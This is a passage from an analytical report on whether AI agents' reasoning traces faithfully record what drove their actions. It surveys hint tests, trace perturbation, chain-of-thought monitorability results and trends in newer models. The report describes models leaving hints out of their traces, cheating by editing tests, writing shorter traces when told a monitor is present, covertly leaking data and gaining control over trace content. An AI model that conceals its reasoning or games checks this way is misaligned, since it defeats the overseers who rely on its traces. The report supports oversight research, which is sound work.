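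One proposal for graded access does include ordinary people. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) would set the availability of reasoning traces separately for academic, business and general users, through ethical licensing, structured reasoning outputs and safeguards that apply across the tiers. According to the paper, full disclosure builds trust, helps people diagnose errors and lets them train small models on the traces, but it also puts intellectual property at risk, makes misuse easier and costs money to provide. Training small models on the traces helps researchers with little money, but it is also largely what puts the developer's intellectual property at risk.

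Like IEEE's stakeholder groups, these tiers disclose different things to different people. But they divide people partly by how much harm disclosure to them could do, while IEEE starts from what each group needs to know. The shop's owner would be a business user. Her customers, whose orders the agent lost, may never have used the model, so none of the three tiers obviously includes them.

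## How often traces leave out what drove the answer

An outside examiner with full access to the shop's agent would still need a way to test whether its traces report what caused its answers. Researchers have three main methods: they plant a cause and check whether the trace mentions it, damage the trace and see whether the answer changes, or read the network's activations to find out when it reached an answer. These methods measure different things, which is largely why people who have read the same papers disagree about how far to trust a trace.

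### Planting a hint

In the usual test, a tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. She then asks again with a hint that points to another option, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, she checks whether its trace includes the professor's opinion as a reason. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose traces include the hint as a reason.

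*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023, using a prompt with worked examples that biased the model towards a certain answer. The model's answers followed the bias, but its traces gave other reasons for them and never mentioned the examples.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were fairly harmless, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others would worry a supervisor, such as a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the answer. Overall, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 did so in 39%. For the class of hints that included unauthorised access,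 the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Models also tended to disclose the hint less often on harder questions. This may not count against the argument that hard tasks force a model to write down its reasoning, because copying a hinted answer takes no reasoning however hard the question is. Anthropic points out that its tasks weren't difficult enough to require a trace.

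Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. They often argued instead that the wrong answer was right, so an investigator reading such a trace would find a plausible argument and no mention of the hint.

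In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the same six categories of hint on twelve models with public weights from nine families, using 498 questions from a broad academic exam and a graduate-level science exam. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

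The type of hint mattered a lot, and so did the method of grading the traces:

| Hint | Disclosure according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure according to a keyword search plus three other models |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
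| An answer from unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor's opinion probably comes from the grading rules. In the keyword search, a phrase such as "the professor said" was enough to count as disclosure, whereas Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that says "the professor thinks D, but let me work it out" and then reasons its way to D would pass the keyword search but might not satisfy a strict judge.

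Judges also make plain mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava checked the model that graded their hint tests and found that it identified only 31% of the traces that mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the hint actually did.

Young found that DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. So each figure describes how R1 performed in a particular test, rather than a fixed property of the model.

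A high rate can also mislead, because a model would score 100% if it mentioned every professor in its prompt, whether or not the professor's opinion affected its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) accounts for such false positives and still finds that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than other models.

### A hint test with numbers

Some answers would have changed even without the hint, since models often give different answers to the same question. Counting those changes as failures to disclose the hint overstates how often traces leave out what drove the answer.

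Suppose a company uses an agent to send each fault report to one of four teams (the figures here are invented). A tester runs 1,000 reports through the agent and records its choices. She then runs them again, adding to each the sentence "The duty manager thinks this is one for" followed by the name of a team the agent hadn't chosen for that report. As a control, she runs them a third time with a sentence of similar length that recommends nothing, "The duty manager is on shift until six this evening".

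| Agent's choice, compared with the original run | With the neutral sentence | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Same team | 880 | 660 |
| The team that the hint names | 40 | 260 |
| One of the other two teams | 80 | 80 |

The agent moved to the hinted team 260 times, and in 110 of those cases it gave the manager's opinion as a reason in its trace. The uncorrected disclosure rate is therefore 42%.

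But the control run suggests that about 40 of the 260 would have moved to that team anyway, which leaves 220 that moved because of the hint. If none of those 40 credited the manager, the true rate is 110 out of 220, or 50%. If all of them did, it is 70 out of 220, or 32%. The tester can't tell which 40 those were, so she should report a range of 32% to 50%.

A tester who skipped the control run could still roughly correct for chance moves. The agent moved 80 times to the two teams nobody had recommended, or 40 times each, so it presumably also moved to the hinted team about 40 times by chance. This assumes that, without the hint, the agent was equally likely to move to any of the three alternatives.

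Young ran each question once without a hint and counted every switch to the hinted answer as caused by the hint. The models ran at a setting that removes most randomness, but any added sentence can change a close decision, so a few of the 10,276 cases probably happened by chance. *CRoS* (2026) describes a design that avoids most of this problem. Testers use open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without help, then hint at a wrong answer that a model would seldom reach by chance.

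To check whether a hint drove a single decision, the tester can replay the prompt many times with and without it. If the agent sends report 17 to the warehouse team in 18 of 20 runs with the hint and 1 of 20 without it, the difference is almost certainly due to the hint.

### Damaging the trace

A hint test checks for one cause at a time. To find out whether the trace as a whole matters, researchers interfere with it. Lanham and colleagues did this in four ways to a model with 175 billion parameters, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

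- They cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole trace with dots.
- They had another model reword it.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population do. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model clearly relied on the altered trace, because it calculated 6% from the false figure. That wasn't among the options, and it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

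The model relied on its traces much more for some questions than for others. Cutting the trace short changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the trace with dots didn't improve accuracy, which is evidence that the model wasn't using the extra tokens for unseen computation. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* emphasises that traces can be quite faithful for certain combinations of task and model size.

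If changing part of a trace leaves the answer the same, this shows only that the model could reach the answer without that part, as it might when finding the square root of 144. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, though perhaps not in the way a reader would assume.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained very small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. Models trained on lightly scrambled traces got 60.1% of the hardest problems right, against 58.0% for a model trained on correct traces, yet none of their traces passed the check. This shows that a trace can help a model without being a valid argument for the answer. However, the experiment doesn't measure faithfulness, and the models had about a thousandth as many parameters as the one Lanham and colleagues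 tested.

Zaman and Srivastava combined the two methods. They took traces that a hint had influenced but that didn't mention it, and pasted them into the original prompt without the hint. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with a probability of 10% when it has never seen the hint. If we add the hint to the prompt but keep the trace the model wrote without it, the probability rises to 30%, so the hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points. If we instead remove the hint but use the trace the model wrote under its influence, the probability is 45%, so the trace carries 35 points of the hint's influence without mentioning it.

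These percentages are invented, but in the three small models that Zaman and Srivastava mainly tested, the professor's opinion did affect answers through the trace on every set of questions. This is part of their case for calling such traces incomplete rather than unfaithful.

A trace that leaves out a hint isn't necessarily a sham, but it can still leave out what an accident investigator needs to know. Suppose the duty manager's remark led the agent to write a lopsided comparison of the teams, and the comparison led it to choose the warehouse. The company needs to fix whatever made the comparison lopsided, but the trace shows only how the agent got from the comparison to the choice.

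They also sampled many traces for the same question and measured how often at least one trace in a group mentioned the hint. In groups of 16, one model mentioned the professor at least once almost 90% of the time, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra samples hardly helped with hints in metadata or visual marks. An accident leaves only one original trace, but an investigator who reruns the logged prompt 16 times has some chance of finding an opinion that the original trace omitted. She is much less likely to learn about a formatting quirk this way.

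### When the model settled on the answer

Researchers who can read a model's activations can look for the point at which its answer was settled. Boppana and colleagues found that this point often came early on easy questions. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for it at every step of the trace in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems.

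Their main tool, the logit lens, converts activations from partway through the network into probabilities for the next word, as if the network had stopped there. After each step of the trace, the researchers recorded whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% and whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two records agreed in 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for one model on planning problems to 91.4% for another on logic puzzles.

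In 58.0% of the mismatches the researchers classified, the internal reading had stopped changing but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. To check whether this text affected the answer, they replaced it with other text, and accuracy barely changed. Cutting the trace at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random one.

The 61.9% figure measures only timing, not the share of reasoning that is faithful. A student who sees the answer in line two of a proof and writes six more lines may still be giving good reasons for it. The measure also tracks the correct answer, so it shows little about how a model settles on a wrong one, which is what accident investigators usually study. The result does show that a model can settle on an answer while its trace still sounds undecided.

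Du and colleagues measured each step's influence without using activations, by restarting models from each step of a trace. They collected ten answers to each of 180 mathematics problems from each of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model met this threshold.

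Among the judges that looked for these steps in the text alone, the best one without extra training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement error allowed. After extra training, 55% to 60% of the steps the judges chose most confidently were consequential when the final answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was correct.

Du and colleagues also ran a kind of hint test on 100 descriptions of personal disputes, in which the model had to decide whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model followed the hint 95% of the time. In most hinted cases, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer, even if it mentioned the hint. A standard hint test would still pass the traces that mentioned it.

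### Catching an agent with and without its trace

Someone supervising an agent may care less about what caused its answer than about whether it is doing something it shouldn't. The trace can leave out a great deal and still serve this purpose, but according to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, whenever a harmful action needs reasoning, the incriminating part has to appear in a form the monitor can read.

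In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much detection improves when a monitor can read the trace instead of seeing only the agent's actions. They did not test whether the trace is true. They found that monitors limited to actions and outputs did far worse than monitors with the trace, which is the best evidence that traces are useful despite their omissions.

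How much a trace helps a monitor depends on what the monitor would otherwise see. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares a monitor that reads the trace with one that sees only the prompt. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 200 of 1,000 tasks by editing the tests it is meant to pass. A monitor that always reports "no cheating" is right 80% of the time. One that reads the prompt is right 82% of the time, because some tasks invite cheating. One that sees the agent's actions reaches 90%, and one that also reads the trace reaches 96%. The monitor with the trace scores 14 percentage points higher than the one with only the prompt, but only 6 points higher than the one that sees the actions. For a company that already logs every action, the relevant gain is 6 points.

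The gain over a simple rule is sometimes zero, as in Li, Ma and colleagues' experiment with hints from an authority.

Monitors also need the trace itself, because the text that users see reveals much less. Using a crude keyword search, Young found words associated with the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### How both sides can cite the same results

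A trace may reveal an agent's plan but not its motive, and the plan alone can be enough for a monitor to catch the agent. The cheating agent might write "I'll change the expected value so that the test passes". A monitor could stop it on that basis, even if the trace never mentions the line in the system prompt about finishing quickly that led it to cheat. Supporters of traces would count this case as a success despite the omission that sceptics would point to.

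The two sides also tend to look at different errors. Suppose hints change the answer in 300 of 1,000 cases, and the hint appears in the trace as a reason in 70% of those, roughly Young's average. Suppose it also wrongly appears as a reason in 5% of the 700 cases where it made no difference. The hint then appears as a reason in 245 traces, and it did change the answer in 210 of them, or 86%.

The other 755 traces don't credit the hint, but in 90 of them, or 12%, the hint changed the answer. Before reading a trace, an investigator would put the chance that the hint changed the answer at 30%. A trace that doesn't credit the hint lowers this to 12%, which is useful but doesn't rule the hint out. For the reminder of an earlier answer, which models disclosed 35.5% of the time, the chance would fall only to about 23%.

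The evidence supports treating a stated reason as a good lead, but a factor's absence from the trace is only weak evidence that it didn't matter. Readers therefore can't conclude from a trace that nothing else was involved. The evidence also undermines the view that agents meet the higher levels as written, at least if a saved trace is supposed to be enough by itself for level 4. The sceptics' stronger claim, that traces aren't a record of reasons at all, fits the results on the school science questions much better than those on the algebra.

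### The missing test on long tasks

Nearly all of these results come from questions with a single short answer, and many come from small models. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) notes that most work on faithful reasoning has studied models rather than agents. An agent's earlier reasoning often stays in its prompt and guides later steps, so a false belief can build up over many steps and lead to harmful actions. In a longer task, the shop's agent might have relied on its sentence "this is the test database" in many later steps.

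*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested two small Qwen models as agents on tasks in which locks changed over time and the agent was not supposed to issue commands that violated them. Reasoning reduced violations, mostly through what the agent wrote just before each action. Keeping old notes in the prompt helped less, and when a later event made a note wrong, an agent that wasn't also reasoning at that moment responded little to the event. When the researchers swapped in reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different value, the agent followed that reasoning even when it contradicted what had actually happened.

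This is some of the best evidence that an agent's trace can drive its actions. If the shop's agent worked the same way, the sentence about the test database probably led to the deletion. The experiment also suggests that investigators should give more weight to reasoning written right before an action than to notes from an hour earlier. But it doesn't show that the reasoning mentioned everything that influenced the agent.

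To settle how often frontier agents' traces leave out what drove their actions, researchers would need to plant possible influences in long, realistic tasks. They might take 200 tasks and put ten factors into each, such as a misleading file name, a manager's preference or an instruction to hurry. They would run each task 20 times with each factor and 20 times without it, and record how often the factor changed an important action and whether it appeared as a reason in the raw trace. People would have to check a good sample of the grading by hand. The researchers would also need to count how often factors that had made no difference appeared as reasons in the traces, and have monitors judge the same runs with and without the traces.

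That comes to 80,000 runs, nearly twice as many as Young's, and each could last hours instead of producing one short answer. Replaying tasks from a saved point just before the decision would reduce the computation needed.

If 95% of traces included the factor that drove the answer, and few presented an irrelevant factor as the cause, there would be little reason to keep traces out of a level 4 log. If half included it, regardless of the task, the sceptics would be right to stop at level 3. If the rate were high for decisions that needed long reasoning and low for others, that would favour accepting traces under conditions.

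## Whether newer models' traces are becoming less informative

Companies regularly replace the models behind their agents, so an assessor also has to ask whether a level awarded today would still be right after the next upgrade. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a level 4 rating, which depends on the agent's reasons, often wouldn't be.

### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It compares Astra, released in September 2026, with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tests in which a second model acts as a monitor. The monitor has to work out, for instance, whether a planted hint changed the answer or whether the tested model cheated on a coding task.

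The monitor's score is the share of bad cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. For example, a monitor that catches 80% of the cheating runs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no innocent cases.

When the monitor could read only the trace, it did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most trace lengths. It generally also did worse when it could see the actions as well. Most of the decline in what traces revealed came from Astra writing less. Its traces were shorter at the same setting, and more of them were empty or nearly empty, which leaves an accident investigator with little or no stated reasoning to examine.

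Much of the gap closed among longer traces of similar length, except on two tests. One used health questions that included a patient's opinion, and the other concerned destructive actions. In both, the planted factor shifted Astra's decisions, but the reason in the trace seemed unrelated to it. This is worryingly similar to the shop's accident, where the investigator wants to know what led to a destructive command.

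Astra's wording was also slightly vaguer. On coding tasks with no legitimate solution, it tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

Some results point the other way. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on its predecessor. On the health questions, Astra's answers cited the patient's opinion more often, even though its traces revealed less about that opinion. But part of the improvement means little, because in one test both models covertly leaked confidential figures and Astra scored better because it hid them less skillfully.

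Astra also seems to misbehave less. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But less frequent misbehaviour wouldn't make the remaining cases easier to explain.

### Harder problems without a trace

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down has less need for an informative trace. AISI measures this ability by making the model answer competition mathematics problems immediately, and it rates each problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. According to the results OpenAI published with the system card, Astra solved about half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached that success rate only on 3.6-minute problems. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its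 figure.

AISI's later estimate, in its trends report of 2 December, is about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 minutes for any earlier model it had tested. These figures come from a Chinese news article on the report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), according to which they are the times a strong competition student would take. The two estimates differ somewhat, but both put the increase at roughly seven to nine times.

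This was much faster than the earlier trend. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5.5's no-CoT time horizon at about three minutes on a broader mix of tasks, and finds that frontier models' horizons had doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings, which would have taken about three years at the old rate. OpenAI did it in one generation. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but an assessor who had used the trend to set an expiry date would have been badly wrong.

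Suppose a bookkeeper needs ten minutes to work out one of the shop's disputed refunds. An agent that can solve only four-minute problems without writing out its reasoning would usually have to write out the calculation, which is why its refund traces were good evidence. An agent that can solve thirty-minute problems that way might not have to. AISI's figures are for competition mathematics, so they don't settle the question for refunds, but the developer could no longer assume that the old measurements held.

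### Control over what the trace contains

Researchers also measure controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own trace, such as to avoid certain words. A low score is better for monitoring. OpenAI found that, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and Astra in 60.9%. In one example, the researchers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about anything else. Its trace described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and it then gave the right answer.

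Models find it harder to control their traces as the traces get longer. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's December results show that recent models still struggle to sustain this control across tens of thousands of words. AISI limits this finding to models given explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models shape their traces without being asked.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly as models received more post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. But six months later, it found that Astra's controllability had risen during reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. OpenAI is still investigating why, but it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the traces.

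Astra sometimes writes shorter traces without being told to. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the researchers added a message saying that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much shorter traces and the monitor missed some attacks, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that could also see the actions still caught them all.

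If the shop uses the system prompt to tell the agent that investigators will keep its traces, the traces might become less useful to them, so an assessor should test the agent with the same system prompt it will have in deployment. Even then, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, up from 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

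OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It asked the model to solve difficult mathematics problems secretly while doing a programming job, and a monitor with full access detected this every time. This supports the middle position that traces are good evidence where the task requires them, though fewer tasks now require them.

### AISI's forecast and its follow-up

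AISI had expected something like this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profits. It examined five sources of information about a model, including its behaviour, traces and internals, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. Taylor personally thought at the time that oversight was "pretty decent" and that people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad.

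The December trends report is the follow-up, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents its main findings. The May forecast gave no dates and allowed for successful intervention, so half a year of decline is only a weak test of it. Taylor and colleagues had predicted the decline, so it is more informative that the speed of some of it surprised them.

AISI's results also suggest that the improved detection from actions in OpenAI's tests of Astra may not carry over to other settings. In a simulated test, recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models had. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

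Legibility has also declined slightly. AISI found that Astra's raw traces were more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, though a reader could generally follow them. A more practical problem was that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A customer who receives only summaries could therefore lose most of the record even if the model's reasoning hadn't changed.

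The decline isn't uniform across models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports less illegible and unfaithful reasoning than in Mythos 5, but also better control by the model over what its trace contains. On one covert-task test, Mythos 5.1 scored 22% without a trace and 14% with one, both new highs, but on another the score fell from 29% to 25%. A new version can evidently become harder to monitor even when its trace is easier to read.

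### Four causes

In its study of 10 November 2026, OpenAI found that the two warning signs, reasoning without a trace and control over the trace, come from different stages of a model's development.

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Developers measure success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. For N tokens, where the model gave the i-th correct token the probability pᵢ, the formula is:

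perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace. This makes sense, because predicting difficult text often requires some working out. To predict the number that follows "with the 15% discount, the total comes to", a model has to do the calculation inside its layers.

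draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. The post asks all frontier developers to publish the relationship for their own models. If it is causal, it will be hard to avoid, since lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining. A developer could keep traces necessary only by giving up some of the improvement it was paying for.

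The second cause is changes in architecture, some of which also improve reasoning without a trace. The other two causes, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, can increase control over the trace.

One plausible explanation involves reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. A model rewarded for following instructions in its answers may learn to follow them in its traces too. Model-generated data, which is text written by earlier models, may also include many examples of reasoning in a prescribed style, from which a new model could learn to write its traces as instructed.

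Neither warning sign is conclusive. A model that can reason silently may still write out all its reasoning, and one that can change its trace when instructed may never do so otherwise. But Astra's scores on direct tests of monitorability also fell.

### Looped models

One architectural change, looping, has received particular attention. A looped model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times before producing the next token, instead of once as in an ordinary model. This allows more steps of computation between written words without making the model larger.

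Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested this on the Ouro models, whose number of loops researchers can change. The larger Ouro model normally runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layers of computation. The researchers gave the models questions that included a helpful cue, such as a user's guess at the answer, and told them not to reveal the cue. They then checked whether the trace still showed that the models had relied on it.

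For the smaller model, going from four loops to eight reduced the monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The scores from traces changed little on the other five types of task. When Wang and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor. These models were all very small, and eight loops is twice what the Ouro models normally use. Still, the results suggest that an assessor should ask how much computation a model does between written tokens, not just whether it loops.

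Whether Astra is a looped model is a separate matter. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, The Information reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance and might have made its thoughts less transparent, and OpenAI disputes that reporting. OpenAI also told Axios that Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer. It says that the model writes out its reasoning less often, but that this was unintentional.

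OpenAI has confirmed that Astra's traces are less revealing and that the model can do much more without them. OpenAI is also quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the increase in *control*, but that leaves open whether architecture contributed to the increase in silent reasoning. An assessor can measure these effects either way, but she would know to expect them if she knew the design in advance.

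### Training models to write informative traces

The best evidence that developers could reverse the decline comes from Anwar and colleagues. They noticed that training usually rewards a trace only for leading to a good answer, so information that would help a monitor can disappear. Their method rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows, beyond what the prompt already reveals (conditional mutual information).

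Suppose a model attempts the same task four times (the figures are invented). In one attempt, it writes in its trace that it should make a backup first, then outputs a backup command. The model would give that command a probability of 0.8 after that trace, but only 0.2 after each of the other three. The average is 0.35, so the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.35), or about 0.83, before an adjustment for the length of the output. If the probability had been 0.8 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because reading the trace wouldn't have helped anyone predict the command.

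The training focuses on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, because the model could otherwise earn the reward by developing a private code.

The researchers first deliberately made some models' traces less informative, then tried to reverse the loss. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write shorter traces, which lowered its average score for complete and readable reasoning from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on graduate-level science questions. Their method recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss.

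In another experiment, they started from a small model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. A monitor reading its traces caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair training and 37.4% afterwards, with few false alarms. The model also cheated in fewer cases, down from 86.3% to 26.6%. The training changed the model's behaviour as well as its traces, so an assessor would have to treat the repaired model as a new one.

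These results are promising, but a monitor that misses more than 60% of the cheating is far from reliable. The reward also does little to encourage informative traces when an agent makes the same choice in almost every run, because there is then little variation for a trace to explain. The shop's agent, for example, cleared the database nearly every time. The experiments also don't show what would happen with a frontier model like Astra, which needs its traces far less. OpenAI is looking into training that encourages monitorability, and says it won't accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

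### How long an assessment stays valid

Some parts of an assessment go out of date faster than others. The lower investigator levels depend mainly on the scaffold. A scaffold that records every command with the time will normally keep doing so whichever model it runs, and an assessor can confirm this in an afternoon. But a level 4 grade that relies on traces can lapse even if the model stays the same.

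One model can write very different traces at different settings. Users can ask Astra for more or less reasoning effort, and at lower effort it leaves monitors less to read. A shop that turned the effort down to save money could lose its evidence without changing the model at all. The following changes should therefore trigger at least a partial reassessment:

| Change | What may have gone wrong | What to repeat |
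|---|---|---|
| New model version, or further training | The agent may no longer need its traces, or may omit more | All the trace measurements |
| Less reasoning effort, or a limit on trace length | Traces may be too short to contain the reasons | The same measurements at the new setting |
| New wording about monitoring in the system prompt | The agent may write less | Tests with planted factors, using the new prompt |
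| Different handling of traces by the provider | Raw traces or summaries may be missing | A check of what reaches the log |
| A new type of task | The old results may not apply | The trace measurements for that task |

A fixed expiry date would be useful only as a backup, in case nobody noticed or reported a change. Between March and September 2026, the effect of further training on controllability went from reassuring to worrying, so even an annual review could have come too late.

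Frequent reassessment needn't be very expensive. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets in OpenAI's monitorability suite, so outsiders can run them on a new model. Redwood Research describes its tests of reasoning without a trace as cheap, and a developer could start with those. A high score on them would be enough to suspend level 4. Keeping level 4 would take more evidence than a low score, because a model can need its trace to reason and still leave an important factor out of it.

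For the shop, that means rerunning the 300 refund cases without traces as soon as the model changes. The old model got 1 of them right. If the new one gets 120 right, it can work out 40% of the refunds without writing a trace. The owner should then treat the refund log as level 3 until the developer has repeated the other tests.

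## Whether agents can answer users' questions about themselves

The user levels don't depend on traces. Level 3 requires an answer to "why did you just do that?" and level 4 an answer to "what would you do if ...?", and almost any agent built on a chat model gives both. But it deserves the levels only if its answers are true. IEEE's definition requires this, but its yes-or-no tests don't check it. Answers to the second question are much easier to check than answers to the first.

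### Asking a model why

Researchers can check a model's answer to a "why" question only if they already know the reason. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, created such cases by supplying the reason themselves. They asked three open models for lists on which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then began the model's reasoning trace with a first-person instruction to leave that item out, and let the model continue as if it had written the instruction itself.

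One version of the sentence gave an absurd reason, that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. The other gave a plausible one, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The researchers used 50 lists, ran each list 100 times for each model and version, and then asked why the item was missing.

| Model | Left the item out: absurd reason | Left the item out: plausible reason | Disclosed the absurd reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
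|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 56.4% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 92.9% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 86.1% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted sentence, the models left the item out less than 1% of the time, so the sentence clearly caused the omissions. When asked about the omissions, the models often made up a more respectable reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The trace contained the cause, unlike in many of the hint tests, but the models' explanations still left it out.

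The absurd reason is a harsh test, because developers train models not to write that they hate humans. The plausible reason is fairer, and its results vary widely. The disclosure rates may also be too low, because Hao and colleagues counted a disclosure only if the model restated the reason and presented it as its own. They also report 30,000 follow-up questions, which is the total number of runs with an inserted sentence, so they seem to have asked "why didn't you mention Einstein?" even when Einstein was on the list. If so, DeepSeek-R1's rate for the plausible reason could be as high as 63% of the runs in which it left Einstein out. The rates for the absurd reason would stay below 20%.

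The experiment covers only lists and three open models, but it gives users good reason to treat an agent's answer to "why" as weaker evidence than the trace, which they usually can't see.

### Predicting a model from its explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) judges explanations by whether they help predict what the model will do next. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model then sees a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age, and predicts what the first model will decide, once without the explanation and once with it.

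The researchers did this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets and five different predictors. Their main measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

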